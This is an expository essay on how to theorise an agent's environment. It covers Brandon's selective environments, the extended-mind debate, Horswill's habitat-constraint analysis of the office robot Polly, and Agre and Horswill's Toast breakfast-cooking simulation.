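Biologists need to be able to say that one organism does better than another *in the same environment*, which would be impossible if every organism had an environment entirely its own. Brandon (1995) defines natural selection as differential reproduction that results from differential adaptedness to a common selective environment. In *Adaptation and Environment*, he distinguishes three kinds of environment. The *external* environment is everything around the organisms. The *ecological* environment is the external environment measured by its effects on their survival and reproduction. The *selective* environment includes only differences that change how well one type does relative to another.

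The three can differ, as an invented example shows. A botanist grows two types of the same plant, A and B, in each of four plots on a hillside.

| Plot | Seeds per A plant | Seeds per B plant | A's seeds relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pebbles | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| White pebbles | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Grey pebbles, drier soil | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Grey pebbles, metal in the soil | 5 | 10 | ½ |

There are four external environments, because every plot differs physically from the others. There are three ecological environments, because the colour of the pebbles makes no difference to either type. There are two selective environments, because drought halves the seeds of both types and so leaves A's relative advantage unchanged, while metal reverses that advantage.

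Biologists measure the environment here by how well the plants do in it. Another species might do worse among white pebbles, and it would then have a different ecological environment on the same hillside. This classification is therefore relative to organisms, but only to types that a biologist can grow side by side. It doesn't require anyone to know what the hillside is like for a plant.

Brandon concluded that explaining an adaptation requires knowing both how fit each type is in each selective environment and how individuals are distributed among those environments. On the hillside, the distribution determines which type produces more seeds on average. If half the plants grow in metal-rich soil and half in the first plot, A averages 12.5 seeds and B averages 10. If three-quarters grow in metal-rich soil, A averages 8.75, which is fewer than B. *Causally Modeling Adaptation to the Environment*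 (Anderson 2019) reports Bruce Glymour's objection that Brandon's requirement does not suit every predictive or explanatory task. Glymour's example was costly plasticity, where the ability to adjust to conditions itself reduces an organism's fitness.

### Adapting the environment instead of oneself

An animal built to run fast on flat ground will probably not be agile among rocks. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, Kirsh distinguishes three ways such an animal could do better. It can adapt to the rocks, migrate to flatter ground or redesign the place, for instance by making paths. Kirsh expects creatures that can redesign their surroundings to have an advantage, because no single body can be good at every task.

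His argument borrows from economics. A lizard has to divide its time between looking for food and hiding from predators. If another minute of foraging is worth more than another minute of hiding, it should forage more, until the two are worth the same. Once it has found the best division, a lizard that keeps the same body and methods can do better only by moving or changing its surroundings so that one of its tasks becomes more beneficial.

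Chimpanzees leave good nut-cracking stones in places where they often need them. If finding a stone takes ten minutes and cracking the nuts takes five, a stone left by the tree cuts the job from fifteen minutes to five. Kirsh adds that the stone might attract predators. A change that improves the environment for one task may therefore make it worse overall, so he treats the selective environment as many task environments laid over one another.

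Some redesigns change what a creature can do or what its actions bring about. Others only reduce the thinking required, which Kirsh calls making an environment more *cognitively congenial*. Drawing on his work, Agre and Horswill give the example of a cook who sets out the right number of eggs before starting. The recipe has the same steps, but the cook no longer has to keep count. Likewise, a saucepan boils water as well as a kettle does, but a kettle also signals when it is time to make the tea.

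### From pockets to public squares

Agre and Horswill call the whole range of such activity *cognitive autopoiesis*. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had used "autopoiesis" for the way organisms act on their surroundings to keep themselves going. Cognitive autopoiesis is the way agents structure their surroundings to support their own thinking. Agre and Horswill sort its results into six zones between a person's body and the wider world:

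| Zone | How it can support thinking |
|---|---|
| The body | A tool still in the hand reminds someone what they were doing before an interruption |
| Clothing | Keys always go in the left pocket and money in the right |
| A temporary workspace | Someone repairing a bicycle lays out the parts in a meaningful pattern |
| Private spaces | A desk or a car keeps tools in the same place for years |
| Shared spaces | People who share a kitchen tell each other when they borrow something |
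| Public spaces | Signs and familiar kinds of building help people find their way |

Zones further out generally depend more on other people. Someone can keep their keys in their left pocket without anyone else's cooperation, but a street sign is useful only if some authority puts it up and strangers leave it alone. Agre and Horswill accept that the zones can fail, and that shared and public spaces can be places of conflict.

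These zones make it harder to say where the agent stops. The causes that led a cook to pour the milk at a particular moment run back and forth between the cook and the kitchen. Agre and Horswill write that it is "almost as if these surroundings were an extension of one's mind". A year later, two philosophers argued that a person's surroundings can literally be part of the mind.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga and Otto, who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Their principle is that if a process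 would count as part of thinking when it happens in the head, it should also count when it happens outside.

They count only some of the things Otto uses as part of his mind. The notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and endorsed the information in the past. Applied to the six zones, these conditions would include some pockets and exclude most street signs, so the agent would extend beyond the skin but not across the whole city.

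In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a close causal connection to a thinking process does not make something part of that process. They also argued that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink on a page has meaning only because people use it in a certain way. Human memory, they added, has characteristic patterns that notebooks lack. People tend to recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, but an entry in the middle of Otto's page is as legible as any other. They concluded only that Otto's mind does not extend beyond his head, not that no mind ever could.

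The point about causal connection is sound but incomplete, because Clark and Chalmers rely on what the notebook does as well as on its connection to Otto. The point about memory depends on how closely two processes have to match before they count as the same kind. A psychologist who wants to predict mistakes will need to distinguish the two cases, because Otto goes wrong when the ink smudges and Inga when she confuses two addresses. Someone who wants to explain why both of them arrive at the museum can ignore this difference. How the dispute is settled matters little for a theory of the environment. As with the filter on the robot's commands, counting the notebook as part of Otto moves a reliable record across the boundary between agent and environment, but it does not change where he ends up. Either way, an explanation of his success has to include the fact that the museum has not moved.

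### Whether every creature fits its environment by definition

One objection to all of these accounts is that they make adaptation trivial. If a thrush's environment contains only what matters to thrushes, and earthworms make the soil they live in, it is hard to see how any creature could fail to fit its environment. Calling behaviour adaptive would then be uninformative.

A version of this objection divides two schools that both insist on studying agent and environment together. Enactivists explain cognition through an organism's activity in keeping itself going, and ecological psychologists follow Gibson. As McGann describes the dispute, Fultot and colleagues accused enactivists of leaving the agent to construct a world out of a meaningless soup. Francisco Varela and others had earlier accused Gibson of the opposite fault, building his account entirely from the environment's side. McGann,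 who is an enactivist, accepts that his school has said relatively little about the environment, and cites Ezequiel Di Paolo's reply that enactivists have not done this work *yet*.

The best answer to the objection is that the agent determines which distinctions matter, and the world determines what happens when the agent acts on them. Suppose a bird can tell red berries from others but cannot tell one red berry from another. Eating a nourishing berry is worth 1 to the bird, eating a poisonous one is worth −2, and leaving a berry alone is worth 0.

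| | Red berries that are nourishing | Average value of eating a red berry | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the hill | 9 in 10 | 0.7 | Eat red berries |
| In the valley | 1 in 10 | −1.7 | Leave them |

The bird can distinguish and do the same things in both places. If it always eats red berries, it does well on the hill and poisons itself in the valley. Its eyes and digestion explain why redness and poison belong in a description of its environment, but they don't affect how many of the valley's berries are poisonous. A second bird that could smell the poison would find some food in the valley, so a fuller description of the same valley would be useful for that bird.

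The same answer applies to organisms that change their surroundings. Levins and Lewontin themselves give the example of white pines in New England, which cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, and hardwoods take their place. An organism can therefore make an environment that its offspring do not fit. Levins and Lewontin also grant that "there is a real world out there". When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz wrote that a horse's hoof is adapted to the ground of the steppe, they objected that rabbits, snakes and grasshoppers cross the same ground without hooves. Hooves suit an animal of a certain size that runs on four legs. This explains why firm ground matters to a horse as it does, but it does not determine whether a particular horse will find any.

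The answer works only if something can matter to an agent without the agent being able to tell that it does. People cannot see ultraviolet light, which bees use to find food, but it can give them skin cancer. An environment made up only of what a creature perceives would leave out this light for people, and so leave out the reason why lying in the sun all day is a bad policy. Gibson's affordances and Brandon's selective environment avoid this problem, because affordances depend on the animal's body and the selective environment depends on how many offspring the animal leaves. If an Umwelt is understood as a private world, however, the objection succeeds, because nothing outside the creature's experience remains that could make its behaviour fail.

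The goal also has to come from something other than the behaviour being judged, or it will be one of Abel and colleagues' empty goals. If an observer infers the bird's goal only from what it does, then a bird that eats red berries in the valley has the goal of eating red berries, and it achieves that goal even when the berries poison it.

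## The argument that calling behaviour adaptive requires a theory of the environment

Nobody could discover by studying only the bird that eating every red berry will feed it on the hill and poison it in the valley. Agre and Horswill rely on the same kind of dependence when they argue that researchers need a positive theory of the environment. Their argument takes only a few lines, and some of its steps are implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

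1. The environment determines what an agent's actions bring about.
2. Behaviour is adaptive if what it brings about serves the agent's goal or its survival.
3. So whether behaviour is adaptive depends on the environment.
4. So we can tell whether behaviour is adaptive only if we know what the environment is like.
5. So we need a principled account of the structures in virtue of which adaptive behaviour is adaptive.

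Agre and Horswill state steps 1, 4 and 5, and move from step 4 to step 5 with the words "in particular". They don't state steps 2 and 3, but these are the obvious way to connect the rest.

### Three readings of the argument

Step 3 is a *constitutive* claim about what it is for behaviour to be adaptive, and is close to a definition. Some accounts of adaptiveness leave the environment out of step 2, but anyone who thinks adaptive behaviour is behaviour that serves a goal in some environment has already accepted step 3. Accepting it doesn't require knowing anything about any particular environment, just as someone can know that any shoe that fits must fit some foot without knowing anything about feet.

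Step 4 is an *epistemic* claim about what someone has to know to find out whether behaviour is adaptive. It doesn't follow from step 3. Whether two people are cousins depends on who their grandparents were, but a child can know who her cousins are without being able to name any of her grandparents. Similarly, the engineer who watched a robot for a week and saw that its behaviour worked in the building can know that the behaviour is adaptive there without having a theory of the environment.

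Agre and Horswill could reply that the engineer has learnt something about the building, namely that this behaviour works there. That is true, but if it counts as knowing "what the environment is like", step 4 is too weak to support step 5, because nobody needs a principled account of a building's structure to know that a behaviour works there. If the phrase requires more, such as a description of the building's layout, the engineer is a counterexample to step 4.

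Step 5 is the *explanatory* claim that we cannot explain why behaviour works, or work out where else it would, without naming the structures it relies on. Suppose two robots have to avoid the furniture in an office with a plain grey carpet. One treats anything with a visible pattern as an obstacle, and the other treats anything that isn't grey as an obstacle. After a faultless week their records are identical. If the office manager then lays a carpet with a pattern in several shades of grey, the first robot will not move, while the second will carry on as before. We could not predict this difference from the records alone, but we could if we knew that the first robot relied on the carpet being plain and the second on its being grey.

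Trying both robots on the new carpet would settle the question for only one more office, and some trials could damage the robot. Horswill (1994), in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes*, describes taking a robot called Polly to the computer science department at Brown University, which had a downward staircase. He thought Polly might have seen the edge and stopped, but he "was not brave enough to test it".

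Part of the explanatory claim follows easily from step 1. If the results of a robot's actions depend on the building, an explanation that describes only the robot omits something its success depended on. The explanation therefore has to mention the environment, but this doesn't show that it has to be principled, since a complete log of every surface the wheels touched would mention the environment too. The case for a principled account is that it might cover places nobody has tried. The argument depends mostly on the need to cover such places, and so on whether anyone can produce accounts that do. Horswill had already published one for Polly two years before his paper with Agre.

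### Habitats and chains of simplification

Polly patrolled the seventh floor of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looking for visitors and giving them tours. Its camera pointed at the floor, so it could see only people's legs, and it asked visitors to wave a foot if they wanted a tour. It processed 15 images a second, each only 64 pixels by 48, and it drove at up to a metre a second.

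In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995), Horswill set out to explain how such a simple machine could do this. He distinguishes specialisation to a task from specialisation to an environment. Designers usually have an explicit definition of the task but rarely a complete description of the environment. Their assumptions about the environment are scattered through the design and may not appear in the program's code at all. Horswill identifies these assumptions by comparing the specialised machine with a more general one that does the same job.

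The method uses three definitions. An agent's *habitat* is the set of environments in which it works. A *habitat constraint* is a condition that some environments satisfy and others don't. Two mechanisms are *equivalent given a constraint* if they behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies it. If all that matters is whether an agent works, this means that, among those environments, each mechanism works exactly where the other does. (The printed formula uses separate symbols for the two mechanisms' environments. Read literally, it would imply that a robot that works in some buildings and not others is not equivalent to itself. Horswill's explanation in words makes it clear that he means to compare both mechanisms in the same environment.)

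The 1994 report gives the example of two animals. One recognises other animals by shape, colour and smell, while the other treats anything that moves as another animal. Horswill writes that where the constraint that lifeless things never move holds, the two behave identically, but the one that relies on motion may need much less machinery.

To analyse a specialised mechanism s, Horswill starts with a general mechanism g and simplifies it one step at a time. Each step is valid given one constraint:

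g ≡ s₁ (given C₁), s₁ ≡ s₂ (given C₂), …, sₙ₋₁ ≡ s (given Cₙ)

He calls the whole chain a *derivation* of s from g. The main result is

Hₛ ⊇ H_g ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

where Hₛ and H_g are the habitats of s and g, and each C stands for the set of environments that satisfy that constraint. In words, the specialised mechanism works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold. The proof is short. Take an environment where g works and every constraint holds. Since C₁ holds there, s₁ works there too. Since C₂ holds, so does s₂, and so on down the chain to s.

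The two sides of the formula need not be equal, because s may also work in places where g doesn't. Three imaginary woods show this for the two animals:

| | Do lifeless things stay still? | Do shape, colour and smell work? | Does motion work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calm wood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A windy wood | No | Yes | No |
| A calm wood where the other animals have no scent and match the background | Yes | No | Yes |

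The result covers the calm wood but not the windy one, where moving leaves fool the animal that relies on motion. In the last wood, this animal succeeds although the general method fails, so the two methods are not, strictly speaking, equivalent given only the constraint about lifeless things. But the result depends on only one direction of each equivalence, that the simpler method works whenever the more general one does.

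### Five constraints on one robot

Horswill summarises Polly's navigation in a table of five constraints and the simplification each allows. The version below adds what a more general robot would do and an example of where each simplification would cause trouble.

| Constraint | A more general robot | Polly | Where this would cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground plane | Measures depth with two cameras | Uses height in the image as a measure of distance | Among low tables |
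| Background texture | Separates objects from floor by some general method | Treats visible texture as an obstacle | On a patterned carpet |
| Corridor network | Plans over every position and heading | Chooses a direction only at intersections | In a building without corridors |
| Grid structure | Searches a map of the corridors for a route | Reduces the difference between its coordinates and the goal's | Where a corridor is missing from the grid |
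| Orientation as memory | Stores its current direction in memory | Uses the way it is facing | Where people turn it round between intersections |

#### Ground plane

To avoid obstacles, a robot has to find out which side has more free floor. One common method uses two cameras. A program matches distinctive features, such as edges, between the two images. It calculates each feature's position from how much it shifts between them, then marks the parts of the floor that have something above them. The matching takes a lot of computation.

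Polly uses one camera. Its program scans each column of the image upwards from the bottom until it reaches a pixel that differs enough from its neighbours. It uses the number of plain pixels below that point as a measure of the free floor in that direction, and Polly turns towards the side where the plain region is taller.

This works because points on a flat floor appear higher in the image the further away they are. Suppose a level camera is 0.5 metres above the floor and has a focal length of 1. A point at distance d and height e above the floor appears at height (e − 0.5)/d relative to the image centre.

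| What the camera sees | Actual distance | Height in the image | Distance if the point were on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point on the floor | 1 m | −0.5 | 1 m |
| A point on the floor | 2 m | −0.25 | 2 m |
| A point on the floor | 4 m | −0.125 | 4 m |
| The edge of a low table, 0.25 m off the floor | 1 m | −0.25 | 2 m |

Among points on the floor, those higher in the image are farther away. Horswill proves the same for a camera that faces forward and somewhat down, as Polly's did.

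A ranking is enough if the robot only needs to compare distances or check one against a threshold, as long as someone converts the threshold. "Stop if something is nearer than 2 metres" becomes "stop if the lowest edge is below −0.25". Horswill calls this substitution *decalibration*, and it needs no constraint on the environment. Using image height does need one. Each object has to rest on a flat floor and be completely in view, and the area directly beneath it has to be exactly the area where it touches the floor. A pyramid on its base satisfies the last condition, but a pyramid balanced on its point doesn't.

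A table doesn't satisfy it either, because most of the tabletop is above empty floor. In a column of the image that passes between the legs, the lowest thing the robot detects is the table's edge, which is 1 metre away but appears where a point on the floor 2 metres away would. A box on the floor 1.5 metres away on the other side appears at about −0.33, lower than the table's edge. The robot therefore turns towards the table, although the table is nearer.

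Anyone who knows the constraint can also predict the size of the error without testing a robot. An edge 0.25 metres up always seems twice as far away as it is, so a robot set to stop 0.9 metres from an obstacle would stop 0.45 metres from this one. An edge 0.4 metres up seems five times as far away. The error is always dangerous because the robot overestimates the distance and so gets too close.

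#### Background texture

Polly also had to separate objects from the floor. No simple test does this in every environment, but the laboratory's carpet had no texture visible to the camera, so a texture detector was enough.

Horswill's exact constraint also allows carpets with a fine pattern. It requires that the floor has only markings finer than some limit, that every object has some markings coarser than that limit, that nothing is nearer than a certain distance, and that the lighting is even. Suppose a carpet's pattern repeats at least 100 times per metre and the nearest visible floor is 0.5 metres away. With a focal length of 1, the pattern repeats at least 50 times per unit of length in the image. Moving further away or viewing the carpet at an angle makes the pattern look finer, so a detector that responds only to patterns coarser than 50 repeats per unit will never respond to the carpet.

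Horswill's proof works better for the floor than for the objects, because distance makes an object's markings look finer too. A box with 80 stripes per metre shows 40 per unit of image at 0.5 metres, which the detector picks up, but 80 at 1 metre, which it misses. In practice, an object's outline usually helps. Horswill notes that even an object with no texture will trigger the detector at its boundary if the whole object is in view and it reflects a different amount of light from the floor.

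The derivation also shows that Polly uses the texture constraint only to separate objects from floor, so in a building with a patterned carpet of a distinctive colour, an engineer could replace the texture detector with a colour detector without changing the rest of the system.

#### Corridor network

The remaining constraints concern navigation. A general path planner takes a detailed description of the building and computes a safe path from start to goal. Each state combines a position and a heading. Dividing a 50-by-20-metre floor into 10-centimetre squares, and headings into 10-degree steps, gives 3.6 million states.

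A robot in an office building spends nearly all its time in corridors, where its only decision is how to keep going. Horswill therefore makes the problem smaller by projecting the full set of states onto the intersections. A robot halfway along a corridor is not at an intersection, so its state has no counterpart in the smaller problem.

He proves that a policy for the smaller problem also solves the full one if the robot's start and goal are both intersections. For each direction, the robot also needs a way of following the corridor that reliably takes it to the next intersection without passing through any other. Finally, it needs to remember which direction it chose, because between intersections it can't work this out from the smaller problem.

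#### Grid structure

The laboratory's corridors formed a grid of four intersections by two. On a grid, the robot doesn't have to search for a route, because it can reduce the east–west and north–south distances to the goal separately, in any order. If the goal is two intersections east and one north, the robot can go north first, last or in between, and each route takes three moves. Agre and Horswill later made much more use of environments that split into parts in this way.

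Horswill (1993) explains that Polly's coordinates only had to put places in the right order along each axis, not locate them accurately, much as image height only had to put obstacles in the right order. The robot stored no information about which places were connected. If it missed a landmark, it had no plan to repair, and could turn back when it recognised the next one.

However, this simplification can prevent a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose workmen close the northward corridor at the goal's end of the grid. A robot that has already gone two intersections east needs to go back west, but a rule that only reduces differences doesn't allow that. A planner would have turned north earlier.

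#### Orientation as memory

After these simplifications, Polly still has to remember whether it is going north, south, east or west, which takes two bits. But a robot that starts going north is soon facing north, so its heading can serve as the memory. As Horswill puts it in the 1995 paper, "Polly stores its state in its motor." Turning the robot writes to this memory, and checking which way it faces reads it.

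This constraint applies as much to the robot as to the building. In the 1993 paper, Horswill acknowledges that another assumption, the fixed tilt of the camera, is more a constraint on the agent than on the habitat. By Sutton and Barto's rule, the robot's heading is part of the environment for a controller that can only send commands to the wheels, though a visitor following the tour would consider it part of the robot.

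The memory depended on the robot's measurement of how far it had turned, which could drift by as much as 45 degrees between one end of the building and the other. Polly therefore distinguished only the four main directions, and corrected its measurement whenever it was lined up with a long corridor. During one long test run, Horswill reset the base after a fault and forgot that this also reset the measurement, so the robot registered "south" when it was facing another way. It completed most of a lap before he realised.

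### Polly in other buildings

The constraints are more useful than a list of everything in the laboratory because they show which changes matter. Over more than a year of Polly's use, people rearranged the furniture, shampooed the carpets, replaced the office lighting and built a small mountain range in part of the laboratory. Polly coped with all this, though Horswill sometimes had to modify the robot slightly. These changes need not affect whether obstacles rest on the floor or whether the carpet is plain.

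Horswill also tested his analysis by taking Polly elsewhere. He predicted in the 1994 report that Polly's obstacle avoidance and corridor following should work wherever there are corridors, the carpets have no texture and all obstacles rest on the ground. For these trials he changed no settings, but he turned off the part of the program that chooses routes because Polly had no map of the other places. The trials therefore tested the constraints on vision, but not the grid or the use of orientation as memory.

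Polly worked on every floor of the laboratory's building except the ninth and the basement. Those two had shiny linoleum instead of carpet, and the overhead lights made reflections in it that moved with the robot. If a reflection appeared close enough, Polly would back away from it and into a wall. The failure fits the texture constraint well, since a floor with reflections does not look plain to the camera.

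At Brown, Polly followed corridors and avoided people, but it had problems that the prediction didn't cover. In dim areas, the edge between wall and carpet was often too faint to detect, so Polly sometimes drove into the wall. Some corridors were narrower than the distance it tried to keep from obstacles. At dead ends, it turned 45 degrees at a time and had trouble getting all the way around without backing into a wall.

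Horswill remarks that nearly any vision system would have trouble in such poor light. If so, the dim corridors don't contradict the formula, because they are outside the general mechanism's habitat too. But the method is limited, because the formula describes where Polly works only relative to where another machine works, and nobody had provided a derivation for that machine. The narrow corridors caused trouble for a routine that gets the robot unstuck, which is not part of the simplified policy that Horswill derived.

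These trials are modest evidence, because the designer ran them himself, mostly in one building, and describes much of his data as anecdotal. But they show that someone can write down in advance where a robot should work, then test it there to find out whether the description was right.

### What Horswill claims for the method

Horswill argues that this kind of analysis explains why a machine works in one environment and not in another, and helps to predict how it will do in new ones. It also produces general results that other designers can reuse, which he thinks are often more interesting than the machines themselves. For example, he considers the constraint that a floor's markings place on *any* edge detector worth knowing, whereas "no one cares what edge detector Polly uses".

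He reused one of these results himself in the 1994 report, which extends decalibration from thresholds to steering. If a controller can directly set how fast an error changes, it can bring the error to zero using any measure that rises with the error and is zero only when the error is zero. Polly can therefore steer between two walls without knowing its distance from either in metres. With the camera described above, a wall 2 metres away on the left and one 1 metre away on the right meet the floor at heights of −0.25 and −0.5 in the image. The robot turns left in response to the difference, which disappears when the two distances are equal. Polly's obstacle-avoidance algorithm also ran on half a dozen other robots, though copying an algorithm is not the same as reusing the analysis behind it.

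Horswill does not claim that his method is a general way of designing specialised agents, and he complains that people often mistake it for a scheme for automatic programming. He used it mainly on machines that already worked, because he seldom understood his sensors and surroundings well enough for his first idea to be reliable. A derivation is wasted effort if its constraints seem plausible but turn out to be false. He also leaves open when designers should specialise at all.

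The method still provides much of what Agre and Horswill ask for in step 5. Horswill describes the constraints that designers build into their agents as "partial theories of the environment". A derivation pairs each constraint, which describes a structure, with the work it saves. This pairing matters because a condition can hold wherever a robot succeeds without helping to explain the success. If all the buildings where Polly worked had an even number of lifts, that fact would not belong in the derivation, because it doesn't justify any simplification.

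### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Someone who analyses a machine after building it may list only the constraints they happened to notice. Horswill's example of the two animals has this problem. The stated constraint is that lifeless things never move, but the simpler animal, which relies on motion, also needs other animals to move. It can't detect a hare sitting still in a calm wood, though the more general animal can, because it uses shape and smell. The stated constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the two animals behave identically.

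Horswill replies that general systems have hidden assumptions too, and he cites the two-camera method as evidence. That method depends on matching features between images, but the laboratory's plain carpet had no features to match. A program can get round this by assuming that the surface is flat wherever it finds no features. It then gives the right answer in an office without measuring the floor, because office floors are usually flat. If a plain surface dropped sharply to another plain surface, a difference in lighting might show where the edge was, but neither surface would have features that revealed the drop. The flatness assumption need not appear anywhere in the program's code, and the designers may not notice it if all their test images come from offices.

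This shows that even a general system depends on assumptions about the environment, and that an engineer who chooses one without doing the analysis knows less about what they are. It also makes it harder to show that Horswill's own list of constraints is complete, because his formula starts from the general system's habitat, which hidden assumptions make uncertain. Starting from a different general system could also lead to a different list for the same robot.

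Horswill concludes that researchers have to study environments by experiment as well as formally. Polly's trouble with carpets illustrates this. The texture constraint fails where two plain carpets of different colours meet, because the boundary appears as an edge in the camera image. The robot then stops as if something were in its way. Horswill therefore added a routine that detects such a boundary when the robot drives straight at it, and makes the robot ignore horizontal lines until it has crossed. On other floors of the building, some boundaries ran parallel to the walls. The routine did not detect those, and Polly stayed in the strip between the boundary and the wall.

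## A worked theory of an environment: the simulated kitchen

Polly's constraints explain how a simple robot could get around an office building. Agre and Horswill applied the same method to a more complicated activity, cooking breakfast. Their program, Toast, plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. It mostly chooses its actions by looking them up in a table, with no plan and no memory of what it has done, yet it can prepare several dishes at once. Agre and Horswill set out to identify the features of the kitchen that let such a simple program succeed.

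This design draws on an older argument by Agre (1988), who objected in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* to the standard AI view that people act by constructing plans, which resemble computer programs, and then executing them. He argued that ordinary life is almost entirely routine, that the world is mostly benign, and that people get along by continually deciding anew what to do. He concluded that researchers should first study the regularities of an activity and then look for the simplest machinery that could produce it. Toast, from Agre and Horswill's (1992) *Cultural Support for Improvisation*, takes this approach about as far as it can go.

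### Breakfast without a plan

Every object in Toast's kitchen has a type, such as egg, spoon or bowl, and each type has a fixed set of states and operations. An action affects only the objects it involves, and may require them to be in certain states. Mixing, for example, requires a bowl, some batter and a clean spoon, and leaves the batter mixed and the spoon dirty. Customers order a type of food, so any egg can fill an order for eggs.

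On each tick of the simulated clock, Toast follows these steps:

1. Choose some food that is already in progress.
2. Look up the action that takes it to its next state.
3. If the action needs tools, choose some of the right types.
4. If the tools are ready, perform the action. If not, reset one of them, for instance by washing it.

In a published sample run, Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and clean up. By tick 6 it had beaten three eggs and put butter in a pan to melt. While the butter melted it put bread in the toaster, and while the bread toasted it began setting the table. It buttered the toast at tick 14 and poured the omelette at tick 15. It then started on pancake batter, returning to the omelette at ticks 20, 25 and 30 to fold, flip and serve it. The second pancake was ready at tick 90, and cleaning up took the last twelve ticks. This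 order came from applying the same few rules to whatever state the kitchen was in, and nobody had worked it out in advance.

Agre and Horswill wrote many versions of Toast, with very different control structures, and each seemed to need its own proof that it worked. They wanted one theory that would cover them all.

### Kings, cars and switches

The theory begins with *factoring*, which means describing an environment as a combination of smaller ones. A king on a chessboard is in one of eight rows and one of eight columns. Its 64 positions therefore combine positions in two smaller environments, each like a corridor with eight offices. A car in an eight-by-eight grid of city blocks also has 64 positions, but it can change only its row or its column in one move, while the king can change both. Agre and Horswill call the king's environment the *parallel product* of the two corridors and the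 car's environment their *serial product*. The king needs 7 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, and the car needs 14.

Factoring is useful because it lets us combine policies for the parts into a policy for the whole. The king follows its row policy and its column policy at the same time. The car follows the policy for whichever coordinate still has to change. Either way, two lists of eight entries replace a list of 64.

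The parallel case can be harder than the serial one, even though both parts make progress at once. Suppose there are two switches, and a switch can only be flipped. In the parallel product, the only action flips both, so if both start off, they can reach only two of their four joint states: both off and both on. In the serial product, each action flips one switch, so all four states are reachable.

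| Available actions | States reachable from both off | Can both switches stay on? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip both together | 2 of 4 | No |
| Flip either one | 4 of 4 | No |
| Flip both, either one or neither | 4 of 4 | Yes |

The middle row shows a gap in the published theory. Agre and Horswill state that the combined policy for a serial product reaches the goal and halts, even if the separate policies only reach their goals. But someone who has turned on both switches has to flip one of them off at the next step, so the result needs a further assumption, such as an action that changes nothing. Adding that action to each switch also solves the problem with the parallel product, because it lets someone leave one switch alone while flipping the other. In the kitchen, they do assume that the cook can always do nothing, which they note "is not a trivial assumption".

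However, a kitchen is not a simple product of its objects. Beating an egg involves both an egg and a whisk, so separate descriptions of eggs and whisks could not include that action. Agre and Horswill therefore describe the objects together in a very small kitchen, then show how a full kitchen relates to it.

### Dropping the other nine eggs

The link between the two kitchens has to be a *simple reduction*, the condition that tells us whether we can drop the lights from the corridor robot's states. In symbols, for every action a in the smaller environment, the full environment must have an action a′ such that

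π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′))

for every full state s′, where π is the projection that drops the extra detail.

Suppose a kitchen contains ten eggs and π keeps only the state of egg 3, which is broken. If the cook beats egg 3 and we then ignore the other nine, we have a beaten egg. If we ignore the other nine first, we have a broken egg, and beating it gives a beaten egg. The two results agree whatever state the other eggs are in. A cook who knows what to do with one egg can therefore use the same policy on egg 3 in the full kitchen.

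The condition fails if the cook needs a clean whisk to beat the egg, because the result then depends on something π drops. So the small kitchen has to include the tools too, at least at first.

### From a full kitchen to a single chain

The reductions rely on two classes of object. A *material* is an object, such as an egg, that ends up in the food and whose states form a one-way chain:

fresh → broken → beaten → cooked → burnt

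Only one action leads forward from each state, and none leads back. A slice of bread has a shorter chain, from fresh to toasted to buttered.

A *tool* does not end up in the food, and the cook can return it to a ready state without changing anything else. The formal definition adds that any action involving both the tool and something else is possible only when the tool is ready. A whisk qualifies because the cook can wash it without affecting the eggs and, in this kitchen, can't beat eggs with a dirty one. A bowl full of batter doesn't qualify, since the cook can't empty it without disturbing the batter. Agre and Horswill list bowls, pans and burners separately, as containers. Containers often have to stay committed to one dish, so kitchens usually have enough of them to allow for this.

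#### Many objects to one of each

The small kitchen contains one egg and one of each tool needed to cook it. A *binding* matches each of these to an object in the full kitchen. If the full kitchen has ten eggs, three whisks and two spatulas, there are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible bindings. If every binding is a simple reduction, the full kitchen is *uniformly reducible* to the small one. This requires objects of the same type to be interchangeable. If one whisk were too bent to beat an egg, no binding that included it would be a simple reduction.

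Bindings formalise *deictic representation*, an idea from Agre's thesis. In deictic representation, an agent represents things by their relation to it and their role in what it is doing. Someone whose car breaks down at night needs the torch they keep in the car, whichever torch that is. Similarly, Toast's recipe mentions "the egg", and a binding supplies a particular egg.

The cook needs a rule for choosing the binding. One rule that works without memory is to take the leftmost egg that isn't cooked yet. The choice could change too early only if an egg further to the left became uncooked. This can't happen, because working on one egg does not affect the others and a cooked egg never becomes raw again. The cook therefore stays with the same egg until it is cooked, and then moves on to the next.

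Some other rules do badly, such as always picking the egg that has made the least progress. With ten fresh eggs, a cook following this rule breaks all ten and beats all ten before heating any, so the first egg is cooked at the 21st action, compared with the third under the leftmost rule. If the supply of fresh eggs never ran out, the cook would keep breaking eggs and never cook one.

#### Ordinary tools to tools that reset themselves

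If the whisk is dirty when the cook needs it, the cook can wash it and then beat the egg. With this habit, the cook can choose what to do next as though the whisk cleaned itself after each use. One action in the simplified kitchen may take two in the real one. This goes slightly beyond a simple reduction and requires Horswill's more general kind, in which a whole policy can carry out a single action.

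Another version of Toast picks up a clean tool each time and leaves the dirty ones lying around. As long as the clean tools last, it never has to wash anything to continue, so it can skip this reduction. Toast behaved much like this in the sample run, using three pans and washing none of them until all the food was ready.

#### Tools that reset themselves to no tools

A tool that is always ready has only one state. Combining it with the egg multiplies the number of states by one, so the cook can ignore the tool and follow only the egg's chain of states, which has one way forward. If the egg has not reached the goal state, the cook takes the next action. If it has, the cook does nothing. If the egg has gone past the goal and burnt, no action can restore it, and the order needs another egg.

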